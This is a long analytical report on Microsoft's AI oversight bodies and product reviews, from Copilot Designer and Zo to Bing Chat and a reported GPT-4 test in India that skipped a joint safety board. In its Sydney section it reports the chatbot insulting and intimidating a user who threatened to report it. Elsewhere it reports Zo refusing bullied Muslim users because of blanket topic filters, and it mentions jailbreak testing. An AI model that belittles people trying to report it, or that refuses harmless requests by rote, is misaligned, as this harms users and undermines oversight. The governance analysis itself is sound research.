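Jones's main complaint was that the tool added harmful content to innocent requests. When he entered only "car accident", one of the images showed a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of a car. Another prompt kept producing realistic pictures of young people with assault rifles, although Jones acknowledged that the tool was fairly good at blocking widespread gun violence and blood. CNBC reproduced his results, according to SiliconANGLE. OpenAI had disclosed in October 2023 that an early version of DALL-E 3 sometimes produced suggestive images, particularly of women, in response to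 harmless prompts.

Jones reported several problems to ORA and sent it examples of the images. The address he used forwarded messages to five employees. He received no tracking number and knew of no deadline for a reply. A senior leader responsible for Copilot Designer told him that reports sent to ORA about the tool did not reach the product team. If so, ORA was collecting evidence of faults without passing it to the people who could fix them. Jones doesn't describe ORA taking a position on whether to withdraw the tool.

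When Microsoft refused to withdraw the product, Jones suggested adding warnings to it and changing its Android age rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". By 6 March, Microsoft had not added warnings he considered adequate. He asked the board committee for independent investigations of the legal department's demand and the decision to keep marketing the product, and for an independent review of how Microsoft handled reports about AI.

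Microsoft responded publicly that it had "robust internal reporting channels" for investigating and addressing such problems, according to The Durango Herald. Jones called the same processes "confusing, inconsistent, and immature" and contrasted them with the company's well-developed system for reporting security flaws. The FTC confirmed that it had received his letter but declined to comment further, Fortune (2024) reported. Microsoft updated its whistleblower policy to cover AI more than a year later.

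The legal department's part in the dispute matters because ORA belongs to that department. Jones was reporting safety problems to ORA while others in the department were telling him, through his manager, to delete a public warning. They may have had a legitimate reason, since OpenAI had not yet fixed the weakness and companies often want to keep such problems quiet until they have a solution. But Jones's letter contained no instructions for exploiting the weakness, and he says the department never gave him an explanation, despite his repeated requests.

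Jones's case is better evidence about product withdrawals than about launches, because Copilot Designer was already in use. It also leaves open whether executives would have listened if ORA or Aether had supported him. Jones pointed out that Google had recently suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people after it produced offensive results. A company can withdraw a feature quickly when its leaders want to, though Google acted after the images had made headlines.

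### How the bodies measure up as ethics boards

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) examines how a board's design affects its ability to reduce the risks of AI. It cites Aether as an existing example and reports that it has 20 members. Many of the paper's criteria also apply to ORA and the sensitive uses review.

Microsoft's bodies are not very independent. Schuett and colleagues consider external boards more independent because company incentives affect their members less. Senior managers can disband an internal board at will, as Microsoft's did with Ethics and Society. Schuett and colleagues also argue that board members should be protected from removal over what they decide. Microsoft has not published such a rule for Aether or for the Sensitive Uses Panel, whose members all appear to be its employees. The company's AI Red Team is more independent, since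 Microsoft describes it as operating separately from product teams, but it looks for risks and does not decide whether a product can launch.

Access to information is the strongest point of Microsoft's arrangement. Employees know whom to ask and understand how the company works, and engineers already take part in Aether's working groups and in sensitive uses reviews. However, Schuett and colleagues warn that managers may withhold or misrepresent information, and recommend checking it against other sources. Jones was offering ORA such a source, but five people monitoring an email address were poorly placed to use it, especially if they did not pass his reports on.

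The comparison on binding power is less damning than it looks, because Schuett and colleagues think it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. The only ethics board they identify with binding powers is Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, not product launches. Few companies would accept an external board that could stop their products.

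External boards without that power have also failed. Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the eleven members resigned in public protest, which put pressure on the company. An Aether member protesting in the same way would have to criticise their own employer or give up their job.

That lack of protection is common in the industry. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI staff at technology companies. One man had started the AI ethics work at his company but left because he feared having to become a whistleblower without protection. Another said that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. The companies are anonymous, so none of this is direct evidence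 about Microsoft. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated or unusually free to speak.

Still, their findings closely match what happened to Ethics and Society. Interviewees said product managers held most of the power because they controlled the money and time for any extra work. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on to persuade colleagues. Some staff had learned to present their concerns as matters of product quality. The Image Creator memo similarly warned of damage to Microsoft's brand, but by the employees' account, Microsoft adopted neither of the remedies it proposed.

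Ali and colleagues also found some support for procedures like Microsoft's. A few interviewees described a mandatory impact assessment that sent any "sensitive use" to a committee for approval. Microsoft uses that term, although other companies may too. The interviewees usually liked this arrangement because it caught problems that less experienced staff might miss. Unlike informal persuasion, a compulsory procedure doesn't rely on one employee being brave or well connected. Microsoft's compulsory training should also help, since product managers may not know that their company has a responsible AI team. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers at large technology companies whether they had heard of one at their own company, and only one of the six who replied had.

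### The case for advisers without a veto

A company may get more from its advisers if they cannot block a launch. Reviewers need engineers to show them unfinished work and admit what might go wrong. If reviewers could stop the product, a team would have reason to approach them late or to describe its plans so as to avoid attention. Ali's interviewees had good experiences when they joined a project at the design stage, because their suggestions could still shape it. When a team consulted them after training its model, both sides had to rush to make corrections before the deadline. Aether's study of GitHub Copilot is an example of what early access makes possible.

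In the year to June 2026, Microsoft's pre-release review handled about ten generative AI products and features every working day. A senior committee that had to approve each one would either delay hundreds of harmless updates or approve them without much thought.

A veto can also weaken the product team's own sense of responsibility. Ali and colleagues found that some product staff treated ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand all the work to specialists, who understood the model less well than they did. Schuett and colleagues similarly worry that teams will assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on a board to do it. Microsoft partly avoids this problem by making a vice president accountable for each division's compliance.

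Montgomery's plan to move Ethics and Society's work into product groups had some of the same advantages. Specialists who work beside designers every day can influence many small decisions that a central team never hears about. But they may end up working for the person whose launch they need to question. The members who stayed in Ethics and Society said their smaller team struggled to carry out its plans.

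Advice works best when the remedy is easy to carry out, as it probably was when Smart Impression's developers required radiologists to approve each draft. Advisers have much less influence when the only adequate remedy is a long delay, an expensive redesign or a withdrawal. A veto matters most in these cases, but executives also have the most reason to resist it in them.

A limited power to delay could preserve most of the benefits of advice. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board might be able to veto a deployment or at least delay it. Under such an arrangement at Microsoft, ORA could hold back any product that met a sensitive-use trigger until the Senior Leadership Team overruled it in writing. The "potential gating" mentioned on Horvitz's website may have worked similarly. Executives would still have the final say, and most products would launch as they do now. The board committee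 could then ask for a list of the times executives overruled ORA and their reasons.

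## Which chatbots and language models were reviewed before Bing Chat?

Whether a general-purpose chatbot counts as a sensitive use depends mainly on how broadly reviewers interpret the injury trigger. A bank's lending system clearly meets the trigger for life opportunities because it affects people's access to credit. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't make decisions of that kind, and any harm it does depends on what people ask and how it replies.

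There is a good case for reporting a chatbot anyway. The triggers cover misuse as well as intended use, so a team can't ignore a danger just because it arises only when troublemakers provoke the bot. Psychological injury is enough on its own to meet a trigger, and a chatbot could cause it by encouraging someone to self-harm. The human rights trigger might also apply to a bot that produces racist abuse, since the rights listed on Eric Horvitz's website include freedom from discrimination. Microsoft's training for bot developers, *Design your bot so that it respects relevant cultural norms*, classes topics that can cause "offense or distress" over race, gender, sexuality or politics as "consequential use cases". This shows that Microsoft took the harm seriously, although the triggers don't use that wording.

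However, the injury has to be significant, and most rude or foolish replies would not injure anyone. Microsoft also taught its staff to recognise sensitive uses through examples with a known customer, a specific purpose and an identifiable group of people at risk, such as facial recognition for police. An employee who had learned from those examples might not think of a chatbot as a sensitive use.

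The injury trigger has been published in two wordings, which makes the question harder. In his 2022 slides, Horvitz asked whether a system "could" result in significant injury, whereas the wording on his website requires a "significant probability" of it. Suppose a chatbot holds 100 million conversations, and one in a million causes someone serious psychological harm. About 100 people are harmed, although the risk in any one conversation is tiny. The chatbot clearly meets the "could" wording, but it meets the "significant probability" wording only if reviewers consider the whole product rather than each conversation. Microsoft has not published a rule on which they should consider.

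Some general chatbots probably meet the injury trigger, especially those meant for teenagers or for emotional support. Microsoft's training material supports this reading, since it extends the trigger to almost any scenario involving children. The trigger fits a tool that suggests computer code much less well.

In January 2021, people noticed that Microsoft had patented a chatbot that would imitate a particular person, living or dead, using their messages and social media posts. Tim O'Brien, who managed Microsoft's AI programmes, replied that the 2017 application "predates the AI ethics reviews we do today" and that he sat on the review panel, according to Snopes' *Did Microsoft Patent a Chatbot That Lets Users Talk to the Dead?* (2021). He called the idea disturbing and said he knew of no plan to build it. His reply suggests that he would have expected the panel to review such a bot. It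 is weaker evidence about chatbots in general, because imitating a dead relative is a specific use with an obvious risk to the bereaved.

### The evidence for each product

In the table, "documented" means outsiders can confirm a measure from published terms or their own tests. "Asserted" means the evidence is a description by Microsoft or one of its employees. "Unknown" means the available accounts do not describe a review. A review may still have taken place, because Microsoft keeps most of them confidential.

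| Product | Known oversight | Review by Aether or ORA |
|---|---|---|
| Zo, a chatbot launched in 2016 | Blocked topics (documented); the product team's handling of complaints (asserted) | Impossible before launch under the sensitive uses process; unknown afterwards |
| Microsoft's marketing assistant, 2019 | The team's use of the company's chatbot guidelines (asserted) | Unknown |
| GPT-3 licence, 2020, and Power Apps, 2021 | None described | Unknown |
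| GitHub Copilot, 2021 | New safety features and monitoring (asserted) | A special Aether study (asserted) |
| Azure OpenAI Service, 2021 | Restricted access (documented); filters and monitoring (asserted) | Unknown |

### Zo

Microsoft introduced Zo in December 2016, nine months after it withdrew Tay. Zo was a social chatbot with the manner of a teenage girl, and it ran first on the messaging app Kik. It used the same technology as Microsoft's Chinese and Japanese chatbots, XiaoIce and Rinna. According to Microsoft, more than 100,000 Americans had talked to Zo by the time of the announcement, over 5,000 of them for more than an hour at a time. The longest conversation lasted nearly ten hours.

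People who talk to a bot for that long may come to depend on it, which is a reason to consider psychological harm. In its announcement, Microsoft mentioned a different danger, promising "strong checks and balances" to protect Zo from being exploited as Tay had been. The most visible safeguard was Zo's refusal to discuss certain subjects. When Bloomberg tested the bot for *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*, Zo declined questions about Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, Brexit and Black Lives Matter.

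Zo cannot have gone through a sensitive uses review before its launch, because Aether's working group did not propose the triggers for one until 2017. The bot stayed in use after that, so someone could have referred it for review later.

There was an occasion to do so in July 2017, the month Microsoft announced Aether. A BuzzFeed News reporter asked Zo about healthcare, and in its fourth message it called the Quran "very violent". Microsoft said that such replies were rare and that it had acted to prevent them. It also said they wouldn't encourage people to keep talking to the bot, which is a concern about engagement more than ethics. Microsoft was happy with Zo's progress and kept it running.

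The safeguards caused a different problem. A filter that blocks words regardless of context prevents another Tay but can hurt the people it was partly meant to protect. Zo sympathized when a writer who tested it for over a year said "I get bullied sometimes." When she added that she was bullied for being Muslim, Zo answered that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It also cut off a conversation about a bar mitzvah but was happy to discuss going to church, according to Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*. Someone applying the injury trigger might well have worried about a bot that rebuffed bullied teenagers because of their religion.

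Microsoft told Quartz that the Zo team reviewed users' concerns and took action where necessary. The bot's reactions to some terms became milder after Quartz contacted the company, but neither article mentions anyone outside the team examining it. Zo may have escaped review for the same reason as Microsoft's old facial analysis features, since it was already on the market when the process began.

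### The 2018 guidelines for chatbot developers

On 14 November 2018, Microsoft published ten guidelines for people who build conversational AI, such as chatbots and virtual assistants. According to the list in Packt Hub, a developer should:

1. define the bot's purpose, and take special care over consequential uses;
2. tell people that they are dealing with a bot;
3. hand the conversation to a person when the bot can't cope;
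4. respect cultural norms and guard against misuse;
5. make the bot reliable;
6. treat people fairly;
7. respect privacy;
8. handle data securely;
9. make the bot accessible;
10. accept responsibility for it.

The practical advice was that developers should measure how often a bot gets things right and keep checking after release, because its performance can change as new people use it. They could use filters to detect offensive messages, and should let a user reach a human on request.

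Lili Cheng, the vice president who announced the guidelines, said that a bot that takes pizza orders, for example, should avoid talking about race, gender, religion and politics (Microsoft (2018)). This is sound advice for a bot with one job but much less useful for a general-purpose chatbot, because people will expect to discuss those subjects with it and its developers can't make it safe just by keeping it to one task.

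A VentureBeat journalist (2018) presented the guidelines, along with Zo's built-in limits, as part of a more cautious approach after Tay. Cheng herself mentioned lessons from Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant, from Zo and from a chat program she had built in 1995, but not from Tay. The link to Tay is plausible because the fourth guideline deals with the kind of abuse that led to Tay's shutdown. An indirect link is also likely, since Cheng mentioned Zo, which Microsoft had designed to avoid Tay's mistakes.

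Aether's role is equally uncertain. Cheng credited "cross-company work focused on responsible AI", which fits Aether, but did not name the committee. The guidelines' examples of consequential uses are a stronger hint. They are access to healthcare, education, employment and finance, all of which also appear in the trigger for life opportunities that Aether's working group had proposed the year before. The bot developers may have borrowed from Aether, or both groups may have arrived at an obvious list separately.

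Cheng said, "These guidelines are just that – guidelines." They did not require developers to produce evidence or get approval. For a consequential use, Cheng suggested that developers pause and ask whether people needed to be involved to provide judgement and empathy. Under the sensitive uses review, a Microsoft employee would have to report the same use to someone outside the project. The guidelines were written partly for other companies, which had no Aether to report to, so the lack of a reporting requirement doesn't mean that Microsoft's own bot teams were exempt from review.

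A year later the company said the guidelines had begun to play a "central role" in its own development work. It gave the example of an assistant that emailed potential customers to find out whether they wanted to buy Microsoft products. Before building it, the marketing team wrote down the assistant's tasks and expected benefits, which helped them identify unusual cases. The assistant passed a conversation to an employee if it couldn't work out what the customer wanted, and the team checked its accuracy on a dashboard, according to Microsoft's *Building responsible and trustworthy conversational AI*.

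This is a reasonable way to build a sales tool, but the marketing team was checking its own work, and the worst likely outcome was an annoyed customer. Microsoft gave no example of the guidelines changing or delaying a chatbot meant for the general public.

At least one piece of the advice later became compulsory. Horvitz's slides show that the 2022 Responsible AI Standard includes a goal on telling people that they are interacting with AI.

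### The GPT-3 licence

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, could write prose, summarise documents and turn plain instructions into computer code. OpenAI gave Microsoft exclusive commercial access to it, according to *GPT-3 for All*. Microsoft's licence allowed it to build the technology into its products, but other companies could still use the model through OpenAI's own service.

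It is unknown whether Aether or ORA examined the deal. The triggers apply to proposed products and services, and a licence is neither, so Microsoft could have followed its procedure without opening a case. A weakness of a review based on uses is that the company may already have committed to the technology by the time a product team has a use to report. Executives could still have asked Aether for advice, as they later did with other OpenAI models.

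The Responsible AI Standard may not have covered the decision either. In spring 2020, Crampton told ITPro that Microsoft had been piloting the Standard for nearly five months and that she expected it to be in use across the company in 2021. So some teams that wanted to experiment with GPT-3 in 2020 may not yet have had to follow it.

One of the first products to use GPT-3 was Power Apps, which helps people without programming experience build software. From 2021, they could describe what they wanted in ordinary language and the model would translate it into a formula. It would be hard to argue that this narrow feature itself met a trigger, although someone could use it to build an app that did. When Microsoft described the feature in its 2021 announcement of the Azure OpenAI Service, it didn't mention a review or any conditions.

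Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Deployment Safety Board in 2021, too late for it to review the original licence. Microsoft (2023) says the board reviewed "several frontier models" but names only GPT-4.

### GitHub Copilot

The best evidence of a review in this period concerns GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. It used Codex, which OpenAI had adapted from GPT-3 for programming. Virtualization Review (2021) reported that GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, released Copilot as a limited technical preview in June 2021.

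The Copilot review was the Aether study that produced more than 30 requests. In his slides, Horvitz classes Copilot as a "disruptive capability" and lists attacks through injected code and malware "at scale" among the security dangers. He describes the work on Copilot as a "special Aether study" but lists a "sensitive uses review" for Custom Neural Voice, the service that imitates a person's voice, so Microsoft was apparently using two different procedures. Copilot may also have gone through a sensitive uses review, but Horvitz does not mention one.

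Aether's study started from what the technology could do, which made it better suited to the risks it found than a review that started from a customer's plan. For example, Copilot might suggest insecure code, and a programmer who trusts it too much might put that code into a hospital's booking system. Months later, a criminal could exploit the flaw and expose patients' records. This harm depends on several people's actions, and nobody could have known beforehand that the hospital would end up using code from Copilot.

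However, the study had less formal force because Aether could only advise. According to Horvitz, its requests led to work across several parts of the company, but he does not name the resulting safety features. His slides also do not mention limits on who could use Copilot or what they could use it for, both of which Microsoft imposed on the voice service.

It is also unclear whether the study came before the first outside programmers used the tool. According to Eric Horvitz's website, Aether examined a pre-release version and gave guidance months before Copilot became generally available. That could mean before the technical preview began in June 2021 or well into it. If Aether reported during the preview, its experts could have learned from real use but would have had no say in the decision to start the preview.

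The evidence that Aether studied Copilot is fairly strong for a company's own account. Horvitz described specific findings in a public talk in June 2022, before Bing Chat gave Microsoft a reason to advertise its early work on language models. But Microsoft has not released the study, so outsiders can't compare the requests with what GitHub changed.

### The Azure OpenAI Service

In November 2021, Microsoft announced that it would offer GPT-3 to other businesses through Azure, its cloud platform. It acknowledged that such models learn from vast amounts of internet text, including vulgar language, racial stereotypes and personal information. It would therefore offer access by invitation only, to customers who had "well-defined use cases" and planned to use the technology responsibly, according to Microsoft's *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models*.

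Customers would also get tools to filter what users typed and what the model produced. They could adjust these filters, since language that suits a video game character may not suit a message to executives. Microsoft planned to monitor the service for misuse and advised customers to have people check the results.

Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI work for Azure's AI services, said that working with the first customers would show how well the safeguards performed and what needed adjusting. Peter Lee had similarly argued after Tay that developers have to learn from real use. Microsoft had opened Tay to everyone on Twitter, but this time it started with a small group of businesses it had chosen.

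In May 2022 the company replaced invitations with applications. Applicants still had to show a well-defined use and follow Microsoft's principles. By then, the service had filters for sexual, violent, hateful and self-harm content. Staff could investigate a suspicious pattern of use and block the person responsible, and an incident team could update the filters if, for example, a new racial slur appeared. In Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service helps customers accelerate innovation with large AI models*, Bird did not claim that the filters would catch everything.

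Microsoft approved the used-car dealer CarMax's use of GPT-3 to condense 100,000 customer reviews into 5,000 summaries for its website. The task was specific, a mistake would seldom hurt anyone, and employees could catch mistakes when they checked the text before publication. An open-ended public chatbot would have been much harder to approve on these terms, because its use is hard to define and nobody can check each reply before the user sees it.

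These conditions resemble the ones Microsoft placed on Custom Neural Voice after its sensitive uses reviews, probably because Microsoft turned the voice controls into a general Limited Access policy and later applied that label to the Azure OpenAI Service. A later version of the terms, Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, gives the company sole discretion over who gets access after vetting. It also lets customers register to change the content filters or abuse monitoring. The review process therefore probably influenced the service indirectly, whether or not anyone submitted the service itself for review.

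None of these documents names the people who vetted customers or explains what they did with an application that met a trigger. A bank that wanted to use GPT-3 to help assess loan applicants would have had to describe its plan to Microsoft, and an employee should then have reported it. This requirement made the service safer than a platform anyone could use without explaining their purpose. But vetting each customer's plan did not settle whether the model was safe enough to offer at all, and Microsoft has not said who decided that in 2021.

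The restrictions also applied only to Microsoft's own platform, so turning a customer away did not necessarily stop the project. In February 2022, Microsoft told people on its product page that they could apply to OpenAI directly for GPT-3 models (Microsoft's *OpenAI Service PREVIEW*). A customer without an invitation to Azure could therefore try to get much the same technology from Microsoft's partner, under OpenAI's rules.

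Microsoft's later reports are clearer about the models themselves. In its 2025 report, Microsoft wrote that its pre-deployment reviews had covered every flagship model it added to the Azure OpenAI Service. That statement describes the period the report covers, so it does not establish whether GPT-3 received the same review when the service opened in 2021.

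## What review did Bing Chat receive before February 2023?

According to Microsoft, its staff tested Bing Chat extensively before releasing it on 7 February 2023, and a safety body it shared with OpenAI approved the release. But Microsoft had already tried GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the chatbot, on members of the public in India, apparently without that body's approval. It is unclear whether Bing Chat ever went through a sensitive uses review.

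| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Microsoft starts testing a chatbot code-named Sydney in India | Microsoft |
| Summer 2022 | OpenAI gives Microsoft access to the model that became GPT-4 | Microsoft |
| 2022, exact date unknown | Microsoft tests GPT-4 in Bing in India | Former OpenAI staff and journalists; Microsoft denied it, then reportedly confirmed it |
| 23 November 2022 | A user complains that Sydney is insulting people | The user, on Microsoft's support forum |
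| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft releases a preview of Bing Chat | Microsoft and the press |
| Later in February 2023 | Users publish hostile conversations, and Microsoft limits their length | Microsoft and the press |

### Sydney before GPT-4

Sydney began as a chat feature that ran on older models. Microsoft started testing it in India in late 2020, according to a company statement that Semafor published in February 2023. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It* quotes a company statement that gives the start only as "more than a year ago". Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's chief executive for advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, though he may have been thinking of a later version.

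In the summer of 2022, OpenAI shared its next model with Microsoft. Microsoft found it much more powerful than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, and began working out how to build it into Bing. A chatbot's behaviour depends heavily on its model, so two years of testing an older Sydney without incident would have been poor evidence of how Sydney would behave on GPT-4.

During the tests, on 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney "became rude" after Gupta compared it to a robot called Sofia. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) quotes the exchange. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, Sydney answered, "No one will listen to you or believe you." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it called Gupta "either delusional or paranoid". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Semafor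 reported that the customer service representative on the forum did not understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing.

Fortune could not confirm that the replies were genuine, though they closely resemble what American users saw three months later. Gupta had also provoked the bot by swearing at it and threatening to expose it, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023). The provocation helps explain the replies but is a weak excuse for them, because users had deliberately provoked Tay in 2016 and Microsoft knew that others would try.

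### The Deployment Safety Board

By 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI had a review procedure that should have covered GPT-4. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit in October 2023, Microsoft wrote that the two companies had set up the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) in 2021, before any law required such a review.

The companies agreed on capability thresholds. If a model reaches one, the DSB reviews it before its first release or before further deployment, for example in a search engine. Staff from the two companies prepare detailed documents for the board on how they identified, measured and reduced risks. The documents also cover attack tests and outside evaluations where appropriate. The review also examines what the model can do, because developers do not know all of a large language model's abilities when they finish training it.

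Microsoft then does its own review of the model inside a product. For example, the DSB might consider how readily GPT-4 produces abuse when asked, while Microsoft's product review would consider whether Bing's filters and instructions prevent that abuse from reaching a user. Both reviews are necessary because a product can make a model safer or bring out problems that the model's developers never saw.

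The DSB's review starts from what a model can do, so unlike the sensitive uses review, it doesn't require anyone to decide first whether a chatbot built on that model meets a trigger.

ORA is connected to the board indirectly, through the Responsible AI Standard it writes. Staff use the Standard and OpenAI's experience to prepare the board's documents. Microsoft does not describe ORA as having a seat on the board, and its statement does not name the members. Microsoft also does not publish the thresholds or say when the companies agreed on them, so the rule may have been vaguer in 2022 than the 2023 description suggests. Both companies stood to gain from releasing GPT-4, so a joint board was less independent than an outside one would have been.

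The few known decisions of the joint safety body, the DSB, come from reporting about OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. In Hagey's account, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's directors in winter 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. If that account is right and all three enhancements reached the DSB, it did not approve everything automatically.

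A later dispute points to a weakness in the DSB, which could review only the models that executives sent to it. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* reports that Altman told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department considered a DSB review unnecessary for GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. It also reports that OpenAI's top lawyer disputed this.

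### The GPT-4 test in India

The claim that Microsoft had bypassed the DSB became public in a New York Times article in June 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said that Microsoft quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the DSB's approval first. He said that the DSB then learned of the tests through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and that it did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing Bing more widely.

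Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied this, saying that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article. His account was second-hand and the denial came from the company that had run the tests, so a cautious reader at the time could reasonably have withheld judgment.

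Later accounts have mostly supported Kokotajlo. In March 2025, Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. One of OpenAI's independent directors heard about the test from an employee after a directors' meeting. Altman had attended the meeting but hadn't mentioned the test, according to Windows Central's summary.

On 7 April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarised its findings. OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the GPT-4 test in India, but Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, learned of it informally. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the breach was "kind of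 completely ignored".

It is less clear who at OpenAI knew about the test beforehand. If OpenAI advised against it, someone there must have known that Microsoft was considering it. Yet Madhyamam also reports that the test was kept from OpenAI's leadership, which probably means the directors, since Altman apparently knew by the time of the meeting. thezvi's *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Hagey's article, says Altman "allowed" Microsoft to run the test. The summaries of Hagey's reporting support only the weaker claim that he failed to report the breach.

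In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who worked on AI safety, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. She said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). Campbell did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" and to know that people were following its safety procedures reliably.

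Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness. Her remark about the low risk is more believable because a more alarming answer would have helped Musk more. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman, but the case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict did not settle what happened in India.

All the named witnesses came from OpenAI, and several had fallen out with its leadership. Kokotajlo resigned because he had lost confidence in the company, and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman. Microsoft's own confirmation is therefore the most important evidence. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India, which contradicts what Shaw had told the Times.

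The exact date of this reversal is uncertain, but the sources support a date between June 2024 and April 2026. Madhyamam places it after the New Yorker article of April 2026, but that account alone is not enough evidence to choose the end of that period. The NZ Herald's copy of the Times article contains only the denial, though republished articles often lack corrections that the original newspaper made later. The summaries of Hagey's reporting from 2025 present the test as fact and do not mention a denial, which would be easier to explain if Microsoft had already changed its position by then.

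Microsoft's reported confirmation also covers only the use of GPT-4. The evidence for the missing approval is still the testimony and reporting from OpenAI's side. It is fairly strong, because Campbell, Hagey and the New Yorker all reached the same conclusion as Kokotajlo, and the New Yorker had documents to work from. Microsoft's own description of the DSB covers deployment as well as first release, and people in India were using the model in a real search engine. These facts would weaken any argument from Microsoft that a small trial was not a release.

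Campbell was probably right about the risk and the precedent. The known harm from the tests was a chatbot insulting people, which is unpleasant but not catastrophic. But the companies had created the DSB for models whose dangers they did not yet understand, and Microsoft could not be sure GPT-4 was harmless until someone had checked. If Kokotajlo and Hilton are right, doing nothing afterwards would have taught both companies that they could skip the review without consequences.

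It is unclear whether Gupta was talking to GPT-4 in November 2022. *OpenAI #12* treats the GPT-4 test and Sydney as the same thing, which is plausible given the timing. Microsoft said in 2023 that it had begun testing the chat feature in India on "earlier models". This was presumably true of 2020, but readers could not tell from the statement that GPT-4 had joined the tests by 2022.

### Microsoft's account of its own review

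In its October 2023 statement, Microsoft used Bing Chat as its main example of how it manages the risks of a new product. Microsoft and OpenAI first attacked the underlying model together to find out how people could misuse it. A team of specialists from different fields then attacked the whole chatbot in many rounds before the preview. Other testers used it as ordinary people would, looking for problems that could arise without hostile intent.

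Microsoft learned from the testers what could go wrong, but not how often. To find that out, it developed measures for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards) and "ungrounded" content, meaning claims that the chatbot's sources do not support. It partly automated these measurements so that staff could repeat them whenever the product changed. If a new filter reduced abusive replies but made answers less accurate, for example, repeating the measurements should show both effects.

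Finally, Microsoft tried to reduce the risks by giving the model hidden instructions about how to behave, using filters to catch harmful replies, and linking answers to websites so that users could check them. It also released the chatbot in stages. Semafor reported that Brad Smith wrote at the time that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms together, and that much of the work was "without precedent".

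This is a serious programme of testing, and more than Microsoft described for Tay. But Microsoft does not say how many testers there were, when the tests took place, what results would have delayed the launch, or how long the test conversations were. Conversation length turned out to matter most. Microsoft also lists a limit on the number of exchanges per session alongside the other safeguards, although it introduced that limit only after the launch had gone wrong. Readers who don't know this could easily credit the original review with a safeguard it had missed.

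The New York Times reported in April 2023 that Microsoft ethicists and other employees had warned in internal documents in 2022 about the technology behind a planned chatbot. They feared it could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and erode the factual basis of society.

These concerns were different from the problems that appeared in February. A tester can notice an insult in a single conversation but can't tell from it whether millions of people have become less careful about facts. Links to sources help users who want to check an answer, but they do little for users who never click on them and nothing for people who read the chatbot's text after someone else has posted it elsewhere. Attack testing would not be enough to address the employees' concerns. Someone senior would have had to decide whether the possible damage justified delaying the product, and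 Microsoft has not described such a decision.

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft to move slowly on building GPT-4 into Bing, because reducing its inaccurate and strange responses might take time. Microsoft went ahead, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. The warning matched what happened in February more closely than the employees' documents did. OpenAI had a commercial reason to want a slower launch, since Bing Chat would compete with ChatGPT, but it also knew the model better than Microsoft did.

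The warning is hard to reconcile with Shaw's statement that the DSB's predecessor approved the release. If that predecessor was also a joint body, OpenAI's representatives presumably took part in the approval. They may have accepted that the model was safe enough while their colleagues still thought the product needed more work. Or OpenAI may have given its advice first and then agreed to the launch once Microsoft had added safeguards. Neither company has published the decision, so it is impossible to tell whether the approval came with conditions.

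### The hostile conversations

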